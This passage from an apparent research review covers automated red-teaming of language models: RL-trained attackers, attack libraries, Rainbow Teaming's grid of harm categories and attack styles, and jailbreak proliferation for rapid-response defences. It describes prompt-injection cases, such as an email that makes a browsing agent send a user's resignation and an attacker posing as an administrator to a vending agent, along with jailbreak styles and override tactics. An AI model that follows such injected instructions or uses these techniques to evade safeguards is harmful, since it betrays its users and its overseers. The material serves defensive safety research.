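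| Attacker | Injection success | Injection style diversity | Jailbreak success | Jailbreak style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown the sample attack | 2% | 0.78 | 1% | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | – | – | 96% | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | – | – | 69% | 0.21 |
| Rule-based reward and closeness to sample | 32% | 0.56 | 89% | 0.31 |
| With repeated attempts and R_div on full embeddings | 42% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.38 |
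| With repeated attempts and R_div on φ_style | 35% | 0.62 | 79% | 0.48 |

Plain reinforcement learning and the curiosity method have no injection results because both need a general judge. On jailbreaks, the full method in the last row kept most of plain reinforcement learning's success rate and had nearly ten times its style diversity. The curiosity method's success rate varied greatly between runs (69% ± 42 points), and Beutel and colleagues noted that its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader. Their version compared each attack only with those from the last ten training batches, whereas Hong and colleagues used the whole history, so the original version may have performed better.

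The jailbreak figures have a serious weakness, because OpenAI's moderation classifier decided whether a reply was unsafe, and any kind of unsafe reply counted. By the rule-based test, which checks whether the reply did what the goal described, the two attackers with repeated attempts succeeded only 3% of the time. The attacker without repeated attempts succeeded 15% of the time, the curiosity method 1% and plain reinforcement learning 0%. The cause seems to be the reward for success, which for jailbreaks was the average of the moderation score and the rule-based score. An attacker model could earn half of this reward by getting any unsafe reply, and it often did only that. The long list of harms therefore influenced the jailbreaks much less than its length suggests. In a further test with one run per setting, the closeness reward increased diversity considerably and the rule-based reward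 did not.

This problem does not affect the injection results, where the rule-based reward was the only reward for success. The 35% and 42% are therefore rates of success at the assigned goals, which makes them the more convincing evidence for the method.

It is harder to tell how much the strategies differed. Beutel and colleagues printed attacks from the first and tenth attempts at a harmless goal, getting the target model to answer a question about Australia's capital. The attacker trained for style diversity made almost the same request both times, with some stray words at the end of the tenth. Beutel and colleagues saw more variety across their method's examples than across those of the other methods, but they acknowledged that there is no agreed measure of diversity. When one success in ten attempts was enough, plain reinforcement learning and the attackers with repeated attempts all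 reached 100% on jailbreaks. By that standard, diversity is the only reason to prefer the more complicated method, so the lack of a good measure matters a great deal.

### Attackers trained against agents

Since 2025, much of this work has targeted agents, which are language models that browse, read email or run code for a user. An injection can make an agent take harmful actions, not just write harmful text. *PISmith* (2026) trains an attacker model against targets with injection defences and rewards it with 1 for success and 0 for failure. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), the reward also depends on whether the agent still completed the user's task. Both attacker models write their own injections rather than choosing from a list of strategies, so they can in principle invent new strategies.

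A good target can leave such an attacker model with nothing to learn from. *PISmith* uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several attacks on the same goal and makes those that beat the group's average more probable. If all of them fail, none beats the average. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) works out how often a group is informative, meaning that it contains both a success and a failure. For K independent attacks that each succeed with probability s, the chance is

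1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With groups of 16, the size Tava used, 81% of groups are informative when the success rate is 10%. When the success rate is 0.1%, fewer than 2% are informative, and nearly all the computing is wasted. A diversity reward cannot replace the missing successes, since it would only teach the attacker model to fail in more varied ways. *Climbing the Hill* proposes a curriculum that starts with easier cases. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) adds other rewards while successes are rare, and trains its attacker on single messages before whole conversations.

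OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in OpenAI's web browser. This attacker gets more information per attempt because it can send drafts to a simulator before it commits to an attack. The simulator returns a full record of how the agent would have reasoned and acted. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

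OpenAI reported that this attacker used new strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI did not publish the earlier attacks it used for comparison or the number of new strategies, so nobody outside the company can check this claim.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker of the same name from GPT-5.5, using roughly as much computing power as OpenAI had spent on reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. In preliminary experiments with a single target model, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of strategies. The researchers restored variety by training it against many targets with different strengths, some of which were being trained at the same time. An attack that works on one target may fail on another, so the attacker has to probe each for its own weaknesses.

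To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed targets and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker had evidently tailored them to particular targets. This doesn't establish how many strategies it had, since an attacker with only one strategy per target would produce a similar result. To judge variety within a single task, the researchers relied on their own reading of the attacks.

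GPT-Red does invent strategies. Early in training it told targets to ignore their instructions, but later it wrote text that imitated the target's reasoning, which the target then continued as if it were its own. Another research group independently discovered this attack at about the same time. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it posed as an administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an item to $0.50.

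On tasks from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human competitors. GPT-5.5 without the special training did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test drafts on the target, and better when it could. Part of GPT-Red's lead therefore comes from a strong base model with many practice attempts. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

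### Choosing from a library

Other systems use attacks that people invented. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present an agent from their security company, Dreadnode. The agent has a library of more than 45 attack methods and more than 450 transforms, which alter a prompt, for example by translating it or adding a role to play. A tester describes in ordinary language what to look for, and the agent selects methods and transforms, runs them, scores the replies and writes a report. If an attack fails, the tester can ask for another approach.

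This agent selects its strategies from a library, although some methods in the library use a language model to rewrite the wording many times. It reached a success rate of about 85% against Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in 2025. The figure comes from the vendor's own case study of that one model, which used mostly known attacks. The agent mainly saves labour, and Dheekonda and colleagues estimate that it reduces weeks of work to hours. A library also lets a developer list the known strategies already tried, which is difficult with an attacker that writes freely. However, the agent cannot use a strategy that is missing from the library until somebody adds it.

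In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) present PIMiner, a system that starts with an empty library and fills it with strategies it invents while attacking a series of training targets. Against a new target, it selects strategies from the finished library without further training and needs only about ten queries per test case. According to Dheekonda and colleagues, AutoRedTeamer, a two-agent system from 2025, also keeps a lasting memory of strategies.

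Wang and colleagues argue that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often do badly against targets they were not trained against. A library may avoid this because its contents do not depend on what the attacker model learned about one target. Wallace and colleagues, however, report that GPT-Red's attacks worked on models outside its training, though these were other versions of GPT and probably shared some weaknesses. PIMiner's targets came from three companies. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for injections against agents, it succeeded in 86.7% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from 2025, so the same library might do considerably worse against newer ones.

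## Rainbow Teaming: searching a grid of attack types

A list of known strategies can also structure a search. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), by Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues at Meta, University College London and Oxford, crosses ten styles of attack with ten kinds of harm to make a grid of 100 cells. The program looks for one effective attack for each cell. A very successful attack can fill its own cell but can't directly displace attacks in the other 99, so the program doesn't need a diversity reward. It also needs no training, because a ready-made language model writes the attacks.

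### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of good solutions of different kinds, whereas most optimisation looks for the single best one. It needs a fitness function f(x), which measures how good a solution x is, and a descriptor d(x), which gives its kind. For each kind z, the search tries to find the solution with the highest f(x) among those with d(x) = z.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, is a simple algorithm for this. It divides the possible kinds of solution into the cells of a grid, called the archive, and each cell holds at most one solution, its elite. The program first puts some random solutions into the archive. It then repeatedly picks an elite at random, changes it a little, and works out the kind and fitness of the result. The new solution goes into the matching cell if that cell is empty or its elite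 is less fit.

Before applying the method to language models, Samvelyan used it on a football video game. His doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), describes a search for situations in which TiZero, a strong football-playing program, does much worse than another program would. He divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and kept the worst situation found for each cell. This produced a map of TiZero's blunders over the whole pitch, whereas a search for its single worst blunder could have stayed near one goal.

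### From role play to misspellings

In Rainbow Teaming, the solutions are prompts and the two sides of the grid are these lists:

| Risk category | Attack style |
|---|---|
| Violence and Hate | Slang |
| Sexual Content | Technical Terms |
| Criminal Planning | Role Play |
| Guns and Illegal Weapons | Authority Manipulation |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | Misspellings |
| Self-Harm | Word Play |
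| Inciting or Abetting Discrimination | Emotional Manipulation |
| Fraud and Scams | Hypotheticals |
| Cybercrime and Hacking | Historical Scenario |
| Terrorism | Uncommon Dialects |

A risk category is a broad class of behaviours, a style is a strategy, and any category can be combined with any style. To start the archive, the attacker model writes requests for the risk categories and then rewrites them in different styles, so the program needs no existing attacks.

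Suppose the program now draws a parent prompt from the cell (Criminal Planning, Role Play). Every prompt in the archive is equally likely to be drawn as a parent. The program also draws a target cell for the new prompt, here (Fraud and Scams, Misspellings). This second draw favours cells with low scores, so the program spends less time on cells that already have an effective attack. Perez and colleagues' few-shot method instead favoured high scores, because it was selecting examples to imitate.

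The attacker model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, rewrites the parent prompt once for each dimension of the grid. The first rewrite changes the subject from planning a crime to committing fraud, and the second adds deliberate misspellings. Styles can be combined, so the new prompt may still ask the target model to play a character.

Each new prompt goes in the cell that the attacker model was told to write for, and no classifier checks that it belongs there. Samvelyan and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a classifier can be wrong and an attacker model without assigned cells might miss whole categories. The drawback is that a prompt is labeled correctly only if the attacker model followed its instructions.

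The program next compares the wording of the new prompt with that of its parent, and discards the new prompt if their BLEU score is 0.6 or more. Otherwise the target model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares the reply with the target's reply to the current elite of (Fraud and Scams, Misspellings). The judge, again a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, picks the more harmful reply without considering the prompts. Because the order of the replies can affect its choice, the program repeats the comparison several times, swapping the order, and takes a majority vote. If the new prompt wins, it becomes the elite and may later be a parent. The original parent stays in its own cell.

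One round takes two calls to the attacker model, one to the target model and four to the judge, and each call usually handles a batch of 16 prompts. At that batch size, 2,000 rounds produce about 32,000 candidates for the 100 places in the grid. A run typically took about two days on a cluster of A100 graphics processors.

Scoring each reply separately would need fewer calls. Samvelyan and colleagues tried this by replacing an old prompt with a new one whenever Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, gave the new prompt's reply a higher probability of being unsafe. The resulting attacks did better than those found with the comparing judge when Llama Guard evaluated them but worse when GPT-4 did, which suggests that the search was exploiting Llama Guard's quirks. The scores also soon reached their maximum of 1, after which almost no new prompt could replace an old one. The comparing judge kept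 replacing prompts even after the archive was full of successful ones.

### Filling the grid

After 2,000 rounds, the ASR was about 92% against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, all small open models from 2023 and 2024. It was at least 90% against the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat. GPT-4 was the judge for the main figures, after a test showed that it agreed with human readers about as often as they agreed with each other.

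These percentages are the share of prompts in the final archive that drew an unsafe reply, not the share of all prompts tried. A cell counts as a success even if hundreds of earlier candidates for it failed. Perez and colleagues calculated their 3.7% from every zero-shot question, so comparing that figure with these percentages would greatly exaggerate the progress between 2022 and 2024.

The ASR also depended on the target's system prompt, the text a developer puts before the conversation. It was 92% against Llama 2-chat 7B without a system prompt, but fell to 51% with the model's original one, which stressed safety. Meta had already withdrawn that prompt because it caused too many false refusals.

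Rainbow Teaming compares the full program with two simplified versions. The "no stepping stones" version ignores the archive and writes every candidate from scratch. The "same cell mutations" version reuses earlier prompts, but each parent can only produce prompts for its own cell, so a trick that works for weapons cannot spread to fraud. Both versions had a lower ASR than the full program against Llama 2-chat 7B, so reusing old prompts and moving between cells both contributed to its success.

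Samvelyan and colleagues repeated the first comparison on trivia questions, using a three-dimensional grid of topics, question words and lengths. They looked for questions that Llama 2-chat 7B got wrong and Llama 2-chat 70B got right. For example, the 7B model said that the ship in *Moby-Dick* was the USS Enterprise. The full program filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for the version that wrote every question from scratch. Its questions were also more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 0.50 compared with 0.60.

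### Particular behaviours

A broad category such as Fraud and Scams lets the program look for any fraud the target model will help with. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, is stricter because it lists 100 particular behaviours. Samvelyan and colleagues used it to compare Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, a 2023 method in which an attacker model repeatedly revises its attack on one behaviour. Using the same attacker model, Rainbow Teaming produced 1,000 prompts and PAIR produced 2,000. The target model replied to each prompt four times, and a prompt counted as successful if at least one reply was harmful.

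| | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts, benchmark's classifier | 1 | 8 |
| Behaviours obtained, benchmark's classifier | 1 | 7 |
| Successful prompts, Llama Guard | 14 | 66 |
| Behaviours obtained, Llama Guard | 11 | 41 |
| Self-BLEU (lower = more varied) | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow Teaming did better by both classifiers, and it also beat the 4 behaviours that PAIR had obtained with a different attacker model in the benchmark's own tests. But by the benchmark's classifier, fewer than 1% of Rainbow Teaming's prompts worked, far below 92%. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less likely to produce an attack for one specific behaviour, which they say also makes it less useful to criminals.

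### Trying the prompts on other models

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested each target's finished archive of prompts on the other models, including GPT-4o. They counted an attack as successful if Llama Guard judged at least one of four replies to the prompt unsafe.

| Search target | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
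| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, the ASR on a new model was about half the ASR on the original target, but individual results ranged from 1% to 93%. Prompts found against the more resistant Llama models usually worked on the weaker Mistral and Vicuna, but the reverse was seldom true. Mistral was so easy to attack that its archive contained almost no prompts that worked on Llama 2. An archive is therefore better suited to reuse if it is built against a model that is hard to attack.

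### The similarity filter

The filter that discards close copies of the parent removed about 24% of the rewritten prompts. Without it, the ASR against Llama 2-chat 7B rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The program had found prompts that worked in almost any category and was placing near-copies of them in many cells. Compression with gzip, which stores repeated passages only once, shrank the filtered archives to about a third of their size and the unfiltered ones to about a sixth.

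The grid alone doesn't guarantee diversity. A prompt that works everywhere is a valuable discovery, but the developer learns nothing new from its ninetieth copy. Jailbreak proliferation, by contrast, produces close variants on purpose. The filter compares a new prompt only with its parent, so two prompts from different parents can still be nearly the same. It also compares only wording, so a thorough paraphrase of the same trick will pass.

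Samvelyan and colleagues found Rainbow Teaming more varied than PAIR, but a later test found the opposite. *OpenRT* (2026) presents an open-source framework that includes many attack methods, among them a version of Rainbow Teaming. That version scored below 0.001 for diversity because it produced almost identical prompts for different requests, while PAIR scored 0.787. The two tests used different measures, and the implementations probably differed too. Samvelyan and colleagues kept their instructions for the attacker model secret to prevent misuse, so anyone who rebuilds the program has to write new ones. The original diversity figures therefore may not hold for other versions of Rainbow Teaming.

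### Retraining Llama 2

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the attacks to train a model to resist them. They ran the program 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives of 100 prompts each, and had the largest Llama 2-chat model write a safe refusal for each prompt in 12 of the archives. They fine-tuned the 7B model on these 1,200 pairs and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three archives. The ASR on those prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. PAIR's ASR on the JailbreakBench behaviours fell from 14% to 0%.

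The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge each fell by less than one percentage point, and a reward model's average rating of its helpfulness fell from 0.518 to 0.513. These figures suggest that fine-tuning did little harm to the model's abilities, but they don't measure how often it refuses harmless requests. A model fine-tuned only on refusals might start refusing harmless questions about fraud or weapons.

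Samvelyan and colleagues' new search against the retrained model reached an ASR of 39% after 2,000 rounds, well below the original 92% but 130 times the earlier 0.3%.

The two figures measure different things. The 300 test prompts were new to the model, but they came from the same program as the 1,200 training prompts, with the same attacker model, categories and target. They were also fixed, so prompts that failed were not revised. The 0.3% therefore shows that the model had learned to refuse the kind of attack that used to work on it. The new search could adapt to the retrained model by keeping the prompts that drew the worst replies and developing them over many generations.

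The new search also had many more tries. With 32,000 candidates for 100 cells, each cell gets about 320. If every candidate had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a cell would be

1 − (1 − 0.003)^320 ≈ 62%

This shows that a very low success rate on a fixed set of prompts is compatible with a high one for a persistent attacker. It doesn't predict the 39%, because the tries in the real search aren't independent and its first drafts were probably weaker than the finished prompts in the test. To find out how well a repaired model will resist attackers, a developer needs to run the search again.

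Samvelyan and colleagues expected that alternating between searching and retraining would make the model even more robust, but they tested only one round. According to Samvelyan, the method has since helped evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models.

### A style that is not on the list

Samvelyan and colleagues chose all twenty categories before the search began, which they list as a limitation. The program can find the most effective use of slang or role play, but it cannot add an eleventh attack style. GPT-Red's strategy of imitating its target's reasoning, for example, fits none of the ten.

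The attacker model could stumble on a strategy outside the listed styles while writing a prompt for, say, Technical Terms. The archive would store that prompt under Technical Terms, then replace it with the next one there that drew a more harmful reply. A full grid therefore shows that the target model is vulnerable to the listed styles, but it can't show that the list is complete.

### More prompts, checked labels and personas

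Later programs kept the grid but relaxed other restrictions. In *RainbowPlus* (2025), Dang, Ngo and Hy dropped the limit of one prompt per cell. Their program keeps every prompt whose reply a judge scores above 0.6. Against Ministral 8B, it collected about 10,400 prompts, compared with the 100 that Rainbow Teaming keeps. They measured variety of wording on only the best prompt from each cell and found it about the same as in Rainbow Teaming, so the diversity of the full collection is unknown.

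Dang and colleagues also ran their own version of the original program on newer models, and it did much worse than in 2024. Depending on the starting prompts, the ASR was 36% to 47% against Llama 3.1 8B and only 3% to 14% against Gemma 2 9B. Better safety training may be part of the reason, but they also ran half as many rounds and used an attacker model with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. RainbowPlus reached 66% to 97% across all their targets when they counted the best prompt from each cell. Some of that lead may come from the judge, because RainbowPlus selects prompts by a small Llama Guard model's score and a larger Llama Guard model evaluated the results. Samvelyan and colleagues had found that selecting prompts by Llama Guard's score inflates success as measured by Llama Guard.

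Dang and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to define the categories, and they suggest automating this in future work.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, dealt with the unchecked labels. They trained four attacker models, each responsible for some of the styles, on a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 styles. The reward for an attack is the average, over the target's replies, of

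p(risk) × p(style) × r

where r is the probability that the reply is unsafe, and the other two terms are the probabilities that the attack has the requested risk category and style. An attack with r = 0.9 and the right risk category (0.9) but probably the wrong style (0.1) earns only 0.08, so an attacker model gains little by submitting role play as misspelling. But the additional style was just the plain request without any disguise, and the grid remained fixed.

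*PersonaTeaming* (2025) adds another kind of rewriting to RainbowPlus, in which the attacker model adopts the persona of an expert red-teamer or an ordinary user. The program can invent more personas during the search, so they aren't limited to a fixed list. A new persona may well change what the prompts request and how they are worded, but it doesn't add an attack style to the grid.

In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026), Mitra varies the strategies themselves. An attack is a combination of parts, such as a strategy, an encoding and a persona, which templates turn into text. This makes each result easy to interpret but restricts the search to combinations of parts that Mitra supplied. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells in a grid of six strategies, six encodings and six lengths. Its judge mainly checked for refusal phrases and gave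 every ambiguous reply a score of 0.4. No attack on one target model scored above 0.4, so the search had no better attacks to build on.

### Searching without a grid

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, removed the grid. Their program groups similar prompts into "species" during the search and uses these groups to choose parents. In principle, a new kind of attack could form its own group without anyone naming it first.

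They tried two measures of similarity, one that compares embeddings and one that uses a language model to judge whether each prompt implies the other. They combined each measure with two ways of forming groups. In the leader method, a prompt joins a group if it is close enough to the group's best prompt. In the density method, it can join by being close to other members, so groups can grow in chains. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three may be grouped even if A and C have nothing in common. With the implication measure, the density method put most of the prompts in one enormous group of mixed subjects.

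Llama 3.1 8B was both attacker and target. Shelar and Desell ran each version of the program ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run, and used OpenAI's moderation classifier to score each run's best 50 prompts from 0 to 1.

| Similarity measure | Way of forming groups | Typical number of groups | Typical score of the best 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Density | 55 | 0.80 |
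| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Density | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | No groups | – | 0.60 |

The version with two groups tied for the highest score, but ten runs were too few to reliably rank the two ways of forming groups. In every version, the best 50 prompts became less varied as the search went on. Having more groups didn't consistently prevent this, so the number of groups is a poor measure of diversity.

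The density method with embeddings gave the most promising result. Its 21 highest-scoring groups had 20 different subject labels, whereas many of the best prompts in the two-group version were rewordings of a few starting prompts. But the labels came from the 50 starting prompts, so their variety shows that the program retained many behaviours and is not evidence that it discovered new strategies. Embeddings mostly reflect a text's subject, as Beutel and colleagues had found when they tried to compare attacks on the same goal. Grouping prompts by embedding may therefore spread one trick across twenty groups because it was used on twenty subjects, and put two different tricks in the same group because both were used to ask about fraud.

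## Jailbreak proliferation: variants of an observed attack

Rainbow Teaming and similar programs look for a model's weaknesses before attackers find them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) expects that attackers will sometimes find a weakness first. It proposes that developers watch for successful jailbreaks after releasing a model and quickly train the safeguards to block every attack of the same kind. One example is very little to train on, so a language model first writes about a thousand similar ones. This step is called jailbreak proliferation. The paper distinguishes it from automated red-teaming because it aims for close variants of a known attack instead of new attacks.

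### Why not a perfect defence

Most research on jailbreaks had aimed at a defence that would resist every attack, including ones not yet invented. Peng and colleagues doubted that anyone would manage this soon. Attackers had publicly broken representation rerouting, one of the strongest defences of 2024, within hours of its release. It changes a model's internal processing to prevent it from producing harmful text. Image recognition was also a discouraging precedent. Researchers there had published thousands of papers over a decade on making classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described the result as "limited progress". Existing attacks often defeated the new defences after some tuning.

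Guards also have trouble with unfamiliar strategies. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. When the same requests were disguised, it blocked 50% of them in a template, 20% in computer code and 12% in encoded form. The underlying requests were the same each time, so the new strategies must have caused the drop.

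Attackers also change their methods over time. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary messages from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels kept the miss rate to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary messages. This needed no new human labels, but it worked only because the jailbreaks changed gradually. If the detector labels a completely new attack as harmless, retraining on that label reinforces the mistake.

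The pessimism of 2024 about preventing jailbreaks has proved fairly accurate, since in late 2025 the AI Security Institute was still finding universal jailbreaks for every system it tested.

### What rapid response assumes

Rapid response needs a judge that can recognise harmful replies after users have received them. The same judge may be unable to block those replies, because chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, and a thorough check may be too slow or expensive to run on every message, especially if a person does the checking. Peng and colleagues therefore assumed that the developer could detect harmful replies afterwards but not in time to stop them.

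Piet and colleagues built a program that detects jailbreaks by separating the trick in a suspicious prompt from the harmful request, attaching the trick to several other harmful requests, and checking the model's replies. If the model complies with those requests too, the trick works. The program missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless messages. The regularly retrained detector missed only 0.2% at the same rate of false alarms, but the new program caught some unfamiliar attacks that the detector missed. Piet and colleagues suggested showing the program's findings to human analysts, because the false alarms made it risky to retrain the detector on those findings automatically.

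The other assumption is that a few successful attacks do little damage. The developer learns of a jailbreak only after it has worked, so the first attackers get what they wanted. That may be acceptable for phishing emails, because a criminal needs many of them and each request gives the developer another chance to notice the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues say rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single reply could directly cause great harm.

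The success of this approach therefore depends on how people misuse models. The developer has more time to react if misuse takes a long series of exchanges, or if people try a jailbreak on mild requests, such as repeating a swear word, before attempting anything dangerous. It also helps if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and companies pay them to report what they find. The hardest attacker to stop this way is one who finds a jailbreak alone, tells nobody and uses it once or twice.

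### From one jailbreak to a thousand

Suppose a publisher finds that its chatbot, which must not name the murderer in a detective novel, gave the name to a reader who asked it to play the retired detective. The publisher now wants to block this trick for every secret in the book.

The attacker model, now used for defence, receives the reader's message and a different forbidden behaviour, such as quoting the novel's last line. It first summarises the message's strategy, which might be to cast the chatbot as a character who would talk freely about the plot. It then writes a new message that uses the same strategy to get the last line. The program repeats this with other behaviours, producing messages that share the strategy but differ in wording and in the behaviour they request.

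Peng and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, as the attacker model. They asked it for 1,000 variants per strategy, divided evenly among different harmful behaviours. Each request contained only one observed jailbreak. They assumed that a developer could not reliably sort jailbreaks by strategy, so a request with two could have combined unrelated jailbreaks and left the attacker model with no single strategy to copy. If the observed jailbreak was a conversation, the attacker model wrote a conversation too.

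A safety-trained attacker model may refuse to generate jailbreak variants, and Peng and colleagues had to take steps to make theirs comply. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the procedure with newer models in *Rapid Poison* and reported that GPT and Claude models refused the task. They used Google's Gemini models instead because developers can adjust Gemini's safety filters.

Finally, the developer combines the observed jailbreaks and their variants with harmless messages, so that a defence can learn to tell the two kinds apart. Peng and colleagues took the harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of messages people sent to ChatGPT, after inappropriate content had been filtered out.

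Peng and colleagues describe proliferation as a form of data augmentation, which machine-learning researchers have long used when examples are scarce. To train a program to recognise cats, for example, they may add mirror images of their cat photographs. The mirror images still show cats, so nobody has to label them. Proliferation similarly labels every variant a jailbreak because the original was one. But a language model can make more kinds of mistakes when rewriting a jailbreak than a program can when flipping a picture.

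### Variants that miss

Peng and colleagues do not describe testing the variants on the target model and discarding those that fail. The size of their training sets also suggests that they kept nearly all of them. With six strategies and 1,000 attempts per strategy, they trained on about 6,000 jailbreaks and variants. For GPT-4o, they used only five strategies and trained on about 5,000.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that many variants were unfaithful and print two examples, both of which use the original attack's technique without requesting the assigned behaviour. One is a coded message that should have been a question about how to break into a computer network, but it decodes to a confused question about how to ensure secure access to one. The other keeps the original attack's long preamble but contains a request for a device to warn a community of an emergency, instead of a bomb. Even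 one of the examples they present as faithful contains a question about self-harm, although its assigned behaviour was identity theft.

A request for a warning device is useless as an attack, and training on it teaches the guard to block the preamble whatever request follows. This does little harm if the preamble has no innocent use, but people also use role play and translation for harmless purposes, and a guard trained on enough such variants might start blocking those uses. The variant that asks for self-harm matters less because it is still a harmful request using the right technique.

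Testing each variant on the target would remove the useless ones, but it would also remove attacks that an attacker could make work by changing a few words. The guard should probably learn to block those too. A judge could instead check only whether each variant still requests something harmful, which would take less compute.

### Five ways to use the variants

Peng and colleagues gave the variants to five defences. Each defence acts on the user's message before the target model replies, so the model can still display its answer as it writes.

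The regex defence uses regular expressions, which are patterns of characters that a program can search for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, writes a pattern for each jailbreak and each variant. It has up to five attempts to write a pattern that matches the jailbreak but none of a set of harmless messages, and a program checks each attempt. The defence then blocks any message that matches at least one pattern.

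Guard fine-tuning retrains an existing guard, here Llama Guard 2, on the jailbreaks, the variants and an equal number of harmless messages. Training makes one pass over the data and adjusts only a small number of added weights. Peng and colleagues then reset the score at which the guard blocks a message, so that the system refused the same share of harmless training messages as before.

The embedding defence used a simple statistical classifier fitted to the embeddings of the messages. Each harmless message counted five times as much as a jailbreak, which discourages false alarms.

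The few-shot guard needs no training. When a message arrives, a program finds the five most similar jailbreaks or variants and gives them to Llama Guard 2 as examples, together with the new message.

The last defence adds text to the message instead of screening it. For each known attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a short reminder of the target model's principles and revises it until the target refuses the attack but still answers a harmless message. When a new message arrives, the system finds a similar known attack and appends that attack's reminder to the message.

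### Six strategies and their altered forms

To compare the defences, Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench, a benchmark with six attack strategies. Each strategy has an ordinary form, which the defences learn from, and an altered form, which they kept out of the training examples for that strategy.

| Strategy | Ordinary form | Altered form |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacker model revises the request until it works | Also uses misspellings, translated words and stray characters |
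| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or a program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells the model how to begin its reply |
| Many-shot | Puts many examples of harmful answers in the prompt | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Approaches the request gradually over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
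| Cipher | Writes the request in code | Uses a different code |

A test is called in-distribution if it uses the ordinary form and out-of-distribution if it uses an altered form. The altered forms imitate attackers who modify a jailbreak after the developer has blocked it.

The harmful behaviours came from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. Peng and colleagues used one set of 100 behaviours to produce the observed jailbreaks, a second set of 100 for the in-distribution test and a third for the out-of-distribution test. Even the in-distribution test therefore required the defence to recognise a strategy applied to a new behaviour.

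The target models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, released in 2023 and 2024, each protected by Llama Guard 2. The judge was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Peng and colleagues modified the many-shot attack because Llama Guard 2 had blocked the original version every time. The modified version still never worked on GPT-4o, so they left it out for that model.

### One example of each

Guard fine-tuning did best. After the developer had observed one jailbreak from each strategy, it reduced the ASR by 99.6% in distribution and 93.6% out of distribution, on average across the target models. Peng and colleagues also give these results as reductions by factors of more than 240 and more than 15:

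| Test | Reduction in ASR | Share of the old ASR that remains | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 99.6% | 0.4% | 1 / 0.004 = 250 |
| Out of distribution | 93.6% | 6.4% | 1 / 0.064 ≈ 16 |

The two ways of reporting the results agree. Dividing the old ASR by exactly 240 would leave 0.42% of it, a 99.6% reduction after rounding.

These are relative reductions, so they don't give the new ASR by themselves. If half of all attacks had succeeded before the update, 0.2% would succeed afterwards in the ordinary form and 3.2% in the altered form. An attacker who altered the strategy would then succeed 16 times as often as one who didn't. A reduction by a factor of more than 15 is still a large improvement, but the 99.6% figure applies only to attackers who keep using the old form.

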